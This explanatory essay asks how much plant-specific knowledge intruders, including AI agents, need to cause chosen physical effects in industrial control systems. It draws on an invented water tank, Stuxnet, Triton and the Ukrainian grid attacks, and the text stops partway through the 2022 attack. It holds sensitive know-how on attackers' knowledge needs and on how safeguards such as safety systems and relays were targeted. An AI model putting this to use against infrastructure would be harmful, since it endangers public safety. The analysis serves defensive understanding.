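# How Much Domain Knowledge AI Agents Need to Affect Industrial Control Systems

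## How industrial control works, and what there is to know about a plant

An industrial control system is the combination of sensors, controllers, software and human operators that runs a physical process, such as treating drinking water, generating electricity or rolling steel. Its computers and devices are operational technology (OT), equipment that monitors or moves physical machinery, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, states that every sector the US government counts as critical infrastructure uses some OT.

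Early OT ran on specialised hardware, used proprietary protocols and was separate from other networks. Owners have since connected much of it to corporate networks and replaced many of its parts with ordinary computers. This lets engineers work remotely and managers monitor production, but it also gives outsiders more ways in. Security specialists have long argued that an intruder who wants to cause a specific effect at a plant must also understand that plant, and that few outsiders do. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, might supply some of this understanding. How much they would need to supply depends on how a plant works and what there is to know about it.

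### The parts of a control system

Most industrial control uses a feedback loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as pressure or temperature, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, a device such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker that acts on the process. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats. According to NIST, a cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment such as pumps and valves.

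As an invented example, a water tank stands on a hill above a small town. The tank is 5 metres deep and its floor covers 100 square metres, so each metre of depth holds 100 cubic metres of water. A pump at the foot of the hill delivers 80 cubic metres an hour. A level sensor reports the depth to a PLC, which starts the pump when the depth falls to 2 metres and stops it at 4. The town uses 30 cubic metres an hour on average, so the tank gains 50 cubic metres an hour when the pump is on. This raises the level by 0.5 metres an hour, and the level falls by 0.3 metres an hour when the pump is off.

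An operator in the town monitors the tank remotely through SCADA, software for watching and controlling equipment across a site or region. The screen shows the depth and whether the pump is running, and an alarm sounds at 4.2 metres. The operator can also change the set points or turn the pump on or off manually from the same screen. SCADA software collects readings at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples). The PLC runs its control loop at the tank, so the tank keeps filling and emptying even if the link to the control room fails.

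Hazardous plants also have a safety system, separate from the normal controls, that brings the plant to a safe state when the process passes certain limits. A refinery's safety system typically has its own sensors, logic and valves. Engineers traditionally kept it physically apart so that a failure of the normal controls could not disable it, though NIST notes that some newer products let the two systems communicate or combine them in one device. Protective relays play a similar role on electricity grids. They disconnect grid equipment when they sense an electrical fault, and can do so without an instruction from the control centre.

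The town's tank has a simpler device, a float switch. When the water reaches 4.5 metres, it lifts a float that opens a contact in the pump's power supply, which stops the pump whatever command the PLC is sending. The switch has no software and no network connection.

### Why safety and availability come before secrecy

According to NIST, the first worry in an office is usually that someone will steal or alter data, while in OT human safety comes first and protection of the process second. Integrity and availability also typically rank above confidentiality in OT. OT has different priorities because its hazards are physical. *Principles of operational technology cyber security* (2024), published by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and partner agencies abroad, lists high voltages, releases of pressure, explosions, speeding trains, and the chemical and biological hazards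 of water treatment, as well as the harm to the public when power or drinking water fails.

Availability matters because many processes run continuously. An office can restart a faulty server, but a plant often cannot restart a controller without stopping production, so its staff schedule outages days or weeks ahead and test software changes thoroughly before installing them. Equipment also stays in place for 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five in an office. Confidentiality matters less than availability, since little would happen if a stranger learned the water level in the town's tank.

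When ASD's ACSC released *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), it observed that many OT systems were designed for safety and reliability rather than cyber security. Older devices often lack encryption and password protection, and NIST warns that they may not have the computing resources to add them. An intruder who reaches the control network may therefore face few further security measures.

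Plants change slowly, which also helps an intruder. ASD's ACSC estimates that a plant's engineering data, such as its network diagrams and schematics, will probably stay valid for five years and may last 20 or more. The agencies do stress the secrecy of this kind of OT data, and they liken an adversary's deep knowledge of an OT system to a foothold inside a corporate network. But newer technology is arriving in these old plants. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which opened a revision of the OT guide, NIST proposed new or expanded guidance on cloud computing, digital twins and artificial intelligence.

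### Four kinds of knowledge

Someone who wants to affect a plant can draw on four kinds of knowledge, which differ mainly in where a person could learn them.

Protocol knowledge means knowing the languages in which industrial devices exchange readings and commands. Much of it is public. Industry groups design standard protocols, and a person who learns one can use it at any plant with compatible equipment. Other protocols are proprietary, known to the vendor and to people who have worked with its products. Someone who knows a plant's protocol can see that a value has changed, but may not know what the value represents.

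Plant knowledge is knowing how engineers built, wired, labelled and configured one particular site. The labels are an important part of it. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), explain that engineers organise control systems around "points". A point is a source of data or a function that someone can control. Each has an identifier, often a bare code, to which engineers may attach a readable name following the site's own conventions. A controller's program is fairly easy to follow when it has names and comments, but Green and colleagues found that it is extremely difficult to analyse without them unless one has other information about the plant.

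Even owners can struggle to assemble a complete record of their plant. ASD's ACSC and its partners (2025) warn in *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* that this takes time and can be complicated at older sites, although much of the information probably exists somewhere in the organisation's files. They also urge manufacturers, and the integrators who assemble systems, to provide full documentation freely, especially for plants delivered ready to run. Operators presumably do not always get it, so vendors and contractors may hold plant knowledge that the operator lacks. Copies may also sit in corporate email or on a consultant's laptop. For this reason, ASD's ACSC cautions that an adversary can often get all the OT data it needs without entering the control network.

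Process knowledge means knowing how the physical process responds to a change, and what limits that response. The principles are public, and any hydraulics textbook explains why a tank fills, but the figures are specific to each site. The level in the town's tank rises at a rate that depends on the tank's floor area, the pump's output and the town's demand. Demand changes by the hour, so the same pump command can have opposite results at different times of day. At night, when the town draws 10 cubic metres an hour, the running pump raises the level by 0.7 metres an hour. During a morning peak of 100 cubic metres an hour, the level falls by 0.2 metres an hour with the pump still running. Most industrial processes are far more complicated than a tank, and NIST notes that OT experts often need to consult experts in the particular physical domain to understand the possible physical effects.

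Operator procedure covers the routines staff use to run the plant, respond to alarms and take manual control. Training courses teach the general practice, and a vendor's manuals may describe how its alarms work. But how well staff handle an emergency depends mostly on local conditions, such as how many people are on shift, how seriously they take an alarm that has often been false, and how long it takes to drive to a remote site. NIST recommends that owners design OT so that it can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and from there to manual operation. An outsider with perfect drawings of the plant still would not know how well a given crew handles those transitions.

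### Reaching a system, disturbing it and choosing an effect

Accounts of attacks on industrial sites often don't separate three achievements that need very different amounts of knowledge. Reaching a system means being able to read from it or send commands to it. This mostly takes ordinary computer skill, and may take very little at a badly protected site. Disturbing a system means changing how it runs, whether or not anyone intended to. A chosen effect is a physical result that someone intended and could predict.

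Causing a disturbance can require almost no knowledge, because some industrial equipment is sensitive. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a paper for the security training organisation SANS, Assante and Lee (2015) point out that intruders who are only trying to discover which devices are on a network can accidentally interrupt necessary communications or make hardware fail. They consider this a significant risk for states that spy on each other's infrastructure, since the victim may mistake the accident for a deliberate act. Intruders who know little about the plant are more likely to cause such accidents. An AI agent that sent commands to learn what they did could cause one without intending any physical effect.

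Causing a chosen effect takes the most knowledge because the person has to predict which device each command will reach, how the process will respond, which safeguards will act and what the staff will do once they notice. A mistake about any of these can produce a different effect or none. Assante and Lee rate a simple denial of service, which stops a system from working normally, as significantly easier than manipulating a process in a designed way.

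Some cases fall in between. Someone who wants to stop a plant by any means needs to know less than someone who wants one machine to fail in a particular way. Greater knowledge does not necessarily mean greater harm, since an accident at a chemical plant can be far worse than a carefully planned effect on a bottling line. The distinction matters mainly for interpreting evidence. When a plant goes down after an intrusion, someone has probably disturbed it, but the outage alone is weak evidence that they understood it.

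### A stranger reads the tank's controller

Suppose a stranger gains access to the PLC at the town's tank and can read every value in it, but has no drawings and cannot see the operator's screen. One value is 310 and slowly rising, another is 1, and two more stay at 200 and 400. Someone who knows the tank would recognize the depth in centimetres, a running pump, and the depths at which the pump starts and stops. The stranger cannot tell whether 310 is a depth, a pressure, a temperature in tenths of a degree or a count of operating hours, or whether 400 is a target, an alarm limit or a capacity. The stranger also cannot tell whether the 1 is a command to the pump or a report that it is running, whether the PLC would overwrite any change on its next cycle, or whether the water supplies a hospital or a car wash.

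Watching the readings for a few days would remove some of the doubt. If a value rises while a switch reads 1 and falls while it reads 0, a human or machine observer might well guess that they represent a level and a pump. But the PLC holds no number for the height of the tank's rim, the operator's habits or the float switch. An observer couldn't infer the float switch from the readings, because it never acts during normal operation.

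Suppose the stranger makes a mistake and the PLC no longer stops the pump at 4 metres. At average demand, the water takes another 24 minutes to reach the alarm mark. An attentive operator notices that the level is still rising and the pump hasn't stopped, then switches it off or sends someone up the hill to do so, leaving only a puzzling entry in the log. If the operator misses the alarm, the water lifts the float an hour after passing the 4-metre mark, and the pump loses power with the water half a metre below the overflow level. Without the float, the tank would overflow two hours after the water passed 4 metres.

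Both safeguards have limits. A float that nobody has tested for years can stick. An operator can only respond to what the screen shows, and NIST cautions that measures that rely on people may be slower than automatic ones, especially if someone has to travel to a remote site. The float also protects against only one kind of error. If the mistake had stopped the pump with the water at 3.1 metres, the float would have done nothing, and at average demand the tank would have run dry in a little over ten hours. A staffed control room would have ample time to respond, but a small utility that nobody watches at the weekend might lose its supply.

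A person who wanted the tank to overflow would face the same obstacles. They would have to know that the float existed and predict how the operator would react, and they could not learn either from the PLC.

### Two accounts of knowledge as the barrier

Two works set out the case that knowledge of the particular plant is the main barrier to a chosen effect.

Assante and Lee adapted a model of intrusions into office networks that analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin had published in 2011. They argued that the model did not directly fit attacks tailored to industrial systems, which they described as having two stages. The first resembles espionage, with intruders seeking access and collecting information about the plant. In the second, they use that information to develop and test something specific to the plant. Assante and Lee hold that, for a meaningful and reliable result, attackers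 must test their work on systems with a similar or identical configuration, and that for larger effects they may have to acquire the physical equipment. There may therefore be a long gap between the stages, during which the plant's owner has little chance of noticing anything, although governments may be able to spot unusual purchases.

Assante and Lee's argument concerns attacks "capable of significant process or equipment impact" and assumes a well-designed plant, with several network layers between the outside world and the controllers. They acknowledge that attackers can skip the first stage if a site has connected its control equipment directly to the internet, or if the attackers have already taken the necessary information from a third party. They also warn that putting the safety system on the same network as normal operations makes a full compromise much easier.

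Green and colleagues try to explain why people describe attacks on industrial control systems as both easy and impossible. They argue that opportunistic disruption can be easy, but targeted manipulation is hard because it requires "process comprehension", an understanding of the physical and computational characteristics and components responsible for the safe delivery of a service. The term covers most of plant and process knowledge. It also includes some operator procedure, because an attacker whose effect needs time to develop must keep staff from noticing and stepping in, and physical effects cannot be erased the way a log file can.

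They thought the two-stage model gave too little detail about the step from gathering information to carrying out an attack. They tried to supply that detail using a small testbed, an isolated set of control equipment built for experiments. Even there, no single device held complete information, so an attacker would have to collect partial records and reconcile them. They expected that an attacker would have to repeat this work at each facility, since two waterworks that do the same job will differ in scale, equipment, age and configuration. They concluded that without detailed knowledge, an attacker is unlikely to manage more than "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption".

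Neither work measured the barrier. Assante and Lee reasoned from a model and illustrated it with two past cases, one of them Stuxnet, malware built for a single plant. Green and colleagues worked on a testbed whose design they already knew, and they did not compare how people with more and less knowledge performed. Their evidence supports the claim that the information is scattered and laborious to piece together, but it doesn't show how long the work takes or how many people could do it. As exceptions, they noted that some simple attacks may work at many sites where an organisation has installed the same device, and that some standard data services spare an intruder the work of matching codes to names. An operator's screen can also help an intruder, because it is designed to make the plant easy to read.

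Both works also predate today's language models, and both treat obtaining information about a plant and interpreting it as a single problem. Language models would affect these two tasks differently. A model trained on a lot of engineering text might make it much quicker to understand a program without comments, match it to a drawing, or recall how processes of that type usually behave. But some of the facts are in a filing cabinet or an operator's memory. A model could guess that the town's tank probably has a float switch, since many tanks do, but it could not learn from the PLC whether this one does or at what height the switch hangs.

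## Stuxnet and Triton: two attacks built for a single plant

Stuxnet, which Assante and Lee used to illustrate their two-stage model, was malware that sabotaged a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers found it in 2010. In 2017, intruders put malware called Triton into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their makers wrote each program for one particular site, and analysts have studied both closely enough to estimate how much knowledge and work they took. Stuxnet probably broke many machines. Triton shut its plant down twice, apparently by accident, and the second shutdown led investigators to the intruders.

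Neither team has described its work, so analysts have had to infer most of what the teams knew from the finished software, traces on infected computers and, in Triton's case, a US indictment whose claims remain allegations.

### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

The plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate a lighter form of the metal from a heavier one. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so engineers link many of them into groups called cascades. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control-system security, spent three years with his team working out what Stuxnet was for. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two very different versions of Stuxnet, both aimed at this one plant. Langner recalls that for months nobody wanted to believe the target was Iran's nuclear programme.

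The usual figure for the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported there that Iran had taken that many out of service and replaced them in late 2009 or early 2010. They inferred that the machines had broken, and suggested that Stuxnet could have been the reason. The dates of the attacks fit this explanation. Stuxnet recorded each computer it infected, and researchers at the security company Symantec used these records to date the attacks on the first victims to between June 2009 and May 2010, according to McCaney (2011), in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*.

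But this type of centrifuge often breaks on its own. Albright and colleagues thought the losses were higher than expected, but called their assessment preliminary. The evidence that the machines were replaced is therefore much stronger than the evidence of why, and an outsider can't tell how many of the 1,000 would have failed anyway.

### What Stuxnet's makers needed

Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* gives the best-known estimate of the work involved in building Stuxnet, putting the core team at five to ten people working for six months. That is two and a half to five person-years of labour, which a small software company could afford. The estimate covers only the core developers, leaving out managers, quality assurance staff and the people who built test systems to match the plant. It also leaves out the work of learning what the plant looked like.

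Learning the details of the target plant was probably a large part of building Stuxnet. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* argues that the makers would first have needed the plant's design documents, because engineers configure each PLC differently. It suggests that an insider might have stolen these, or that an early version of Stuxnet or some other malware might have collected them. Both explanations are guesses, but the claim that the makers must have had the documents is stronger because the finished program so closely matched one configuration.

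The makers also needed somewhere to test the program. The same analysts expected them to have built a mirrored environment with the necessary control hardware, as Assante and Lee's model would predict. Symantec's finding that the code was mostly free of bugs, which is rare in malware, supports this.

Langner went further and argued that control hardware was not enough, and that the makers had to build a working test cascade and run it with real uranium gas. Schneier (2013) relayed this point to a wider audience in *More on Stuxnet*. Tests on controllers alone can show whether a program runs properly, but not how a centrifuge behaves when the program interferes with it. If Langner is right, the makers acquired their process knowledge by experiment, using machines and material that hardly anyone outside a government can get. No one has produced the cascade or a record of it, so this too is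 an inference, although an informed one.

Langner also estimated that more than half of the development cost went on hiding the attack rather than on breaking the centrifuges. Concealment mattered because the damage took time and staff who noticed it could have stepped in, as Green and colleagues later explained. The makers therefore had to consider what the operators would see and how they would interpret it, which is part of knowing operator procedures.

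Stuxnet was eventually discovered because it spread too widely. McCaney reports that Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, and that the malware's ways of copying itself carried it far beyond its initial target. Copies reached security companies, which analysed them. The makers may have miscalculated, or they may have accepted a risk of exposure for a better chance of reaching the plant. Either way, the exposure resulted from how the program spread between ordinary computers and had little to do with the makers' understanding of centrifuges.

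### Do these demands confine such attacks to strong states?

When Stuxnet became public, many commentators took it as a sign that computers would help the weak against the strong. The political scientist Jon Lindsay called this the thesis of a "cyber revolution" and divided it into three claims: that the internet gives weaker actors an advantage, that attack is becoming easier than defence, and that anonymous attackers cannot be deterred.

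Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argued that the facts of the case supported the opposite view on each point. Turning access into a usable weapon required intelligence about the target, specialists from several fields and a great deal of testing, and the makers still could not be sure of the outcome. Actors who can meet those demands tend to be powerful already. Lindsay concluded that cyber capabilities "marginally enhance" the power of stronger actors over weaker ones, and that attack is harder and defence more feasible than people generally suppose. He added that states find such operations most attractive when deterrence is working, because a government turns to covert sabotage when it fears the consequences of an open strike.

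This is a useful argument about cost, but it rests heavily on one case. A strong state's success with Stuxnet doesn't show that a weaker group with a different aim would fail, because Stuxnet's makers may have spent more than they needed to.

Langner, who analysed the same malware, also made this objection. He agreed that its makers had great resources but argued that later attackers would not need those of a nation state. If more than half the cost went on concealment, an attacker who did not mind being noticed could avoid that expense. Someone who wanted to damage a plant once, openly, would have fewer requirements than someone who wanted to wear it down for months.

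Langner's other reason was that experts can package what they know into software, as Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* reported. The "genius mastermind" is needed only to find weaknesses and work out how to use them. Once that work is available in a convenient program, the skill required to assemble a particular attack will "drop dramatically", as already happened with ordinary malware.

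Lindsay and Langner disagree mainly about how much of the knowledge needed to attack one site can be reused at another. Knowledge of a protocol or a widely used controller is easy to reuse. The layout of Natanz was no use elsewhere, so a group that inherited Stuxnet's code would still have needed drawings of its own target. Langner's argument is strongest for crude damage to common equipment, and Lindsay's for a precise effect at an unfamiliar plant. Langner wrote before today's language models, which are in some ways a more flexible form of the packaging he described, since users can ask them questions that no toolmaker foresaw.

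Other scholars took up the wider question of whether there had been a cyber revolution. *A Cyber Disagreement* is a debate between Lindsay and Lucas Kello of Oxford University, whose 2013 article had warned of the revolution's perils to theory and statecraft. Lindsay has since changed his reading of Stuxnet in one respect. In the description of a talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, he presents it as part of two decades of covert campaigns. Most earlier studies, including his own, had treated it as a single act of cyber warfare. The new reading makes the effort behind Stuxnet harder to estimate, because if its makers drew on years of earlier spying, the six months of programming were only the last and most visible part of the preparation.

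### Triton: two shutdowns at a Saudi plant

In 2019, Blake Sobczak of E&E News, an energy news service, published the fullest public account of Triton. He identified the site as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea that covers 3,000 acres and makes more than 5 million tons of petrochemicals a year. The US indictment does not name the plant, but Hart Energy notes that the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia.

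The intruders targeted the plant's safety system, and Triton gave them complete remote control of it, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). This alone would not have caused an accident. Similarly, disabling the float switch on the town's water tank would not make the tank overflow, because the PLC would still stop the pump at 4 metres. The danger comes when something else goes wrong and the safety system can't stop it. Attackers could cause that fault deliberately, and E&E News reported that these intruders had also reached the normal control system. At a refinery, the result could be an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

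They never got that far. On a Saturday evening in June 2017, with only a skeleton crew on duty, the safety system took part of the plant offline for no apparent reason. Specialists from the manufacturer ran tests on site, took the suspect controller back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. In CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who later investigated the case, said that this first inquiry covered mechanical and engineering causes but not a cyber attack. The operator attributed the outage to a malfunction and restarted the plant.

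At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system stopped part of the plant again. Engineers in the control room could see nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time, six controllers were affected instead of one, and the engineers searched more widely. They noticed unusual traffic between parts of the network that should have been separate, and Gutmanis found the intruders' tools on a workstation. He told CyberScoop that the intruders had left them there because they had grown "somewhat complacent". Each outage lasted about a week and cost the plant a good deal in lost production.

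Nearly everyone who has studied the case thinks the intruders did not mean to cause either shutdown. Analysts at FireEye, the security company the plant hired, had "moderate confidence" that the intruders were developing a way to cause physical damage and had stopped the plant inadvertently, according to Security Affairs. Robert Lee, Assante's co-author and the head of the security company Dragos, said the same at a conference in 2018. He used the case to argue against seeing such attackers as invincible, according to The CyberWire's *TRISIS/TRITON and the rise of malware built to kill* (2018). The best evidence is circumstantial, namely that the shutdowns gained the intruders nothing obvious and exposed an operation that someone had worked to hide.

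The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that an employee of a Russian defence research institute and his accomplices designed Triton so that they could damage the refinery and injure people nearby. It also alleges that they studied similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried and failed to break into the company that owned them. But E&E News reported that the attackers' ultimate goal was unknown. Some people in the industry suspect that the Saudi plant was itself a trial run for another target.

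### How much the intruders knew

The intruders tailored Triton to the exact model and software version of the safety system that the plant used. SecurityWeek reported an inference that they had worked out the system's protocol themselves, since it was proprietary and had no public documentation. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* adds that the attack's planners would have needed access to the equipment. Neither claim rests on direct evidence, but it is hard to see how else anyone could have written the program.

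The indictment alleges that they also learned from the plant itself by reading the safety system's historical logs, which the refinery kept on its own computers, and studying how the equipment communicated on site, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. An intruder can evidently learn about a plant from the records its engineers keep to run it.

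The public accounts disagree about how long all this took, and the evidence doesn't support a single figure. According to the indictment, the intruders entered the company's network in May 2017, less than eight weeks before the first shutdown. Gutmanis said they had been inside for a long time. The CyberWire reports Lee's view that the group first appeared in 2014 and 2015, and that it wrote its tools only after exploring its target. FireEye wrote in 2019 that the group had spent almost a year inside a victim's network before it reached the safety system's workstation, although press reports differ on whether this was the Saudi plant or a second one. The group may have spent years preparing and only weeks on the final phase.

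Despite all this study, the program had faults. The FBI attributes the August shutdown to software bugs in Triton, which several safety controllers detected as an anomaly, causing the plant to enter a safe state automatically. The intruders had revised the program after June, but it failed again. Stuxnet's makers apparently avoided this kind of error by testing on a copy of their target. Triton's makers may have had one of the controllers but no faithful copy of the plant's whole safety system. If so, they couldn't see how their program and that system behaved together until they ran it at the working refinery. This is a guess, but it would explain why such a skilled group made the same kind of mistake twice.

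### Knowing a device and knowing a plant

Many analysts concluded that the intruders behind Triton knew the device but not the plant. Dragos' *TRISIS*, which uses another name for the malware, notes that every safety system is unique to its site. An attacker would need specific knowledge of the process to understand what a change would do to it, and would have to modify the malware for each new victim. The report also warns against confusing a safety system's security with its safety. If an intruder gets into the system but the system still stops the plant when it should, its security has failed but people remain safe.

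The security researcher samvartaka (2018) applied Green and colleagues' argument to Triton and reached a similar conclusion. Getting to the safety controller may look fairly simple, but designing a damaging attack is "neither easy nor scalable", because the attacker would have to study each plant afresh.

This is probably right, but Triton is weaker evidence for it than it seems. According to the FBI, the program failed because of bugs, so gaps in the intruders' knowledge of the device, or of their own code, stopped them before ignorance of the process could have. The indictment alleges that they knew enough about the plant's shutdown procedures to cause a catastrophic failure. Prosecutors have an interest in making that claim, and nothing in the public record tests it. But the attack's failure doesn't show that the intruders lacked this knowledge.

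As this case shows, an intruder's mistake inside a safety system is more likely to cause a shutdown than an explosion. Engineers design these systems to stop the process when they detect a fault, even one the engineers didn't foresee. A shutdown costs money and carries its own risks at some plants, but it also brings engineers to investigate. The intruders needed to avoid triggering one until they were ready to use the safety system, and they didn't know the system well enough to do that.

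Some knowledge about a plant isn't stored in any controller. Gutmanis's team had the owner's permission, expert training and physical access, but the plant was still "a black box" to them when they arrived, and they had to interview employees to find out how it worked. The FBI reports that after the August shutdown, the intruders came back for a file server that held records of how the refinery had responded. Dark Reading presumes that they wanted to make recovery harder the next time. If so, they had noticed a gap in their knowledge of operator procedure and were trying to fill it.

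The defenders also made a mistake. In June, the manufacturer's specialists knew the safety system better than the intruders did, but they looked for a broken part instead of signs of an intrusion. This gave the intruders another two months.

| Kind of knowledge | Stuxnet: probable source | Triton: probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and device | Matching control hardware on a test bench (inferred) | A specimen of the safety system and the makers' own study of its protocol (inferred) |
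| Plant | Design documents, stolen by an insider or by malware (inferred) | Logs and other records kept at the plant (alleged in the indictment) |
| Process | A working test cascade with uranium gas (inferred) | Unknown; the indictment alleges enough to cause a catastrophic failure |
| Operator procedure | Unknown; the money spent on concealment suggests some (inferred) | Records of the plant's response, sought after the August shutdown (reported by the FBI) |
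| **Result** | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced (reported), with Stuxnet as the cause (inferred) | Two emergency shutdowns and discovery (documented), with physical damage as the aim (inferred and alleged) |

### What Triton adds to the dispute over states

Triton offers some support to both Lindsay and Langner. The US government attributes it to a Russian state research institute, so the two best-documented attacks built for a single plant both appear to be the work of states. Journalists and researchers generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally confirmed it. FireEye's analysts had high confidence that the Russian institute was involved in the Triton intrusion, but told their customers that they had no specific evidence that it had built the Triton malware. They inferred from the institute's claimed expertise that it could have done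 so.

An experiment by the security company Nozomi supports Langner's view. According to The CyberWire, its researchers built their own version of Triton in two weeks for a few thousand dollars. Andrea Carcano, the company's co-founder, concluded that such work was "no longer for the elite", because equipment, documentation and samples of earlier malware had become so easy to obtain. The researchers had a somewhat easier task than Triton's developers, since they knew such an attack was possible and could study the original. But later attackers would have the same advantage, as Langner had predicted.

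Carcano made the same distinction as Dragos, saying that building the malware was not complex but building an attack was. Nozomi's researchers did not have to understand a refinery, deceive its staff or remain unnoticed for months. Their two weeks are a fair measure of how long it took a skilled team in 2018 to learn about one device. Nobody has published a comparable figure for learning about a plant.

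## Attacks on electricity grids in Ukraine and Poland

The teams behind Stuxnet and Triton each prepared for one plant. Intruders have attacked Ukraine's electricity grid several times, so it is possible to compare what they knew each time. Investigators have described blackouts in 2015, 2016 and 2022. Polish investigators have also published two reports on a December 2025 attack on wind farms, solar farms and heat plants.

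A grid carries electricity from power stations along high-voltage transmission lines to local distribution networks, which supply customers. The lines meet at substations, where transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers connect or disconnect each line. Opening a breaker cuts off whatever it feeds. Grid staff do this routinely, such as before maintenance, normally without causing harm. An attacker therefore needs unusually little process knowledge to cause a blackout deliberately. Someone who knows which breaker feeds which town can predict the result without knowing much electrical engineering.

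### Ukraine, 2015: people at the operators' screens

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by attacking three regional distribution companies within half an hour of each other. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for control systems, is based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The team could not examine the technical evidence itself, but it found that the separate accounts agreed. It reported that intruders had operated breakers at more than 50 substations.

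The intruders used the companies' own control software, opening most of the breakers from dispatchers' computers that they had taken over remotely. The dispatchers could watch this happen but could no longer use their keyboards and mice. The software supplied much of the knowledge that an outsider would have lacked. Its screens showed which substations the company ran and which breakers it could open, and it turned each click into a command that the equipment could execute.

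E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) concluded that the intruders caused the blackout by operating the control system directly, not through the malware that many press reports blamed. (E-ISAC is the body through which North American electricity companies share information about threats.) Investigators found malware at all three companies, and it helped the intruders get in and slowed the recovery.

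E-ISAC and SANS date the start of the campaign to March 2015 and think the intruders had access for more than six months before the blackout. The three companies used different systems to manage distribution, so the intruders had to learn each one. They also wrote corrupted software for communication devices at the substations. The analysts have high confidence that the intruders tested their work beforehand, but they infer this from how professionally the attack went, as nobody has found a test bench. Assante and Lee, who co-wrote the analysis, concluded that the attack followed every stage of their own two-stage model. They considered the intruders' patient study of their targets a greater strength than their tools or technical expertise.

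The intruders put much of their effort into delaying recovery. They erased computers, broke the links that carried commands to substations, and interfered with backup power and telephones. This suggests that they knew something about operator procedure and had considered what staff would use in an emergency.

Substations at one of the companies stayed disconnected for three hours. SecurityWeek puts the longest outages that day at six hours. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the blackout was short and affected a small share of the country's customers, but say the companies would probably rate it as high or critical.

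### Kyiv, 2016: protocol knowledge in software

At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a substation belonging to Ukrenergo, the national transmission company, lost power, and part of Kyiv lost electricity. Ukrenergo switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018), a researcher then at Dragos. Neowin's *New study hints at the potential motives behind the 2016 blackout* reports that workers closed the breakers about an hour after the attack. OT Security Notes (2026) puts the lost load at roughly 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's consumption, for one hour, but these are teaching notes and a weak source for such a figure. The length of the intruders' preparation is less clear than for the 2015 attack.

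This time the commands were issued by a program, which analysts call Industroyer or CrashOverride. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malware to attack a grid and to produce the physical effect semi-autonomously, without a person working the operators' screens. Its developers had built their protocol knowledge into the code, so whoever ran it needed to know less about the protocols.

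Langner had predicted this kind of packaging after Stuxnet. Dragos' first analysis, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, warned that the makers had designed the program as a framework that others could use against grids in other countries. Those users would presumably still have needed plant knowledge of their own targets, as would anyone reusing Stuxnet's code.

The blackout lasted only about an hour. *Anatomy of an attack* calls its direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the malware could have done, and it is odd that someone built such an elaborate tool for so short an outage.

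### Cutting power and damaging equipment

Dragos later re-examined the malware's code and Ukrenergo's network logs and concluded that the blackout was meant only as a first step. The intruders had also tried to disable protective relays, but failed because of how they implemented that part of the attack. According to SecurityWeek, Slowik believes they had hoped to cause wider outages and physical destruction.

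This is an inference about motive from code and logs, and the intruders have never confirmed it. If it is right, the attack succeeded at the easier of two tasks, opening breakers, which are designed to be opened. The harder task was damaging a transformer, which requires pushing it beyond its limits while its protective relays are disabled. Like a disabled safety system, a disabled relay does no harm until something else goes wrong, so the intruders would also have had to predict how the grid would behave and what its crews would do.

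Nobody knows whether the attackers could have done so. As with Triton, a device-level mistake stopped them before their understanding of the process was tested. The failed attempt shows that they knew what relays are for, and perhaps that they planned to exploit the relays' absence, but it is no evidence that the plan would have worked. It also gives grid operators a reason to check that protection is working before they reconnect a line after an attack.

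### Ukraine, 2022: the victim's own control software

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion, intruders tried to black out part of Ukraine with a successor to the Kyiv malware. The target was a regional energy provider, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on the security of operational technology. The new version did less than the original and, for example, had no component for erasing data.

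That October, intruders did cause an outage. Mandiant, the security company that responded to the attack, described it in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023). Analysts use the name "Sandworm" for a group in Russia's military intelligence service. On 10 October, the group used a program already in the victim's SCADA software to send commands to substations. Two days later, it erased data on the victim's office computers.

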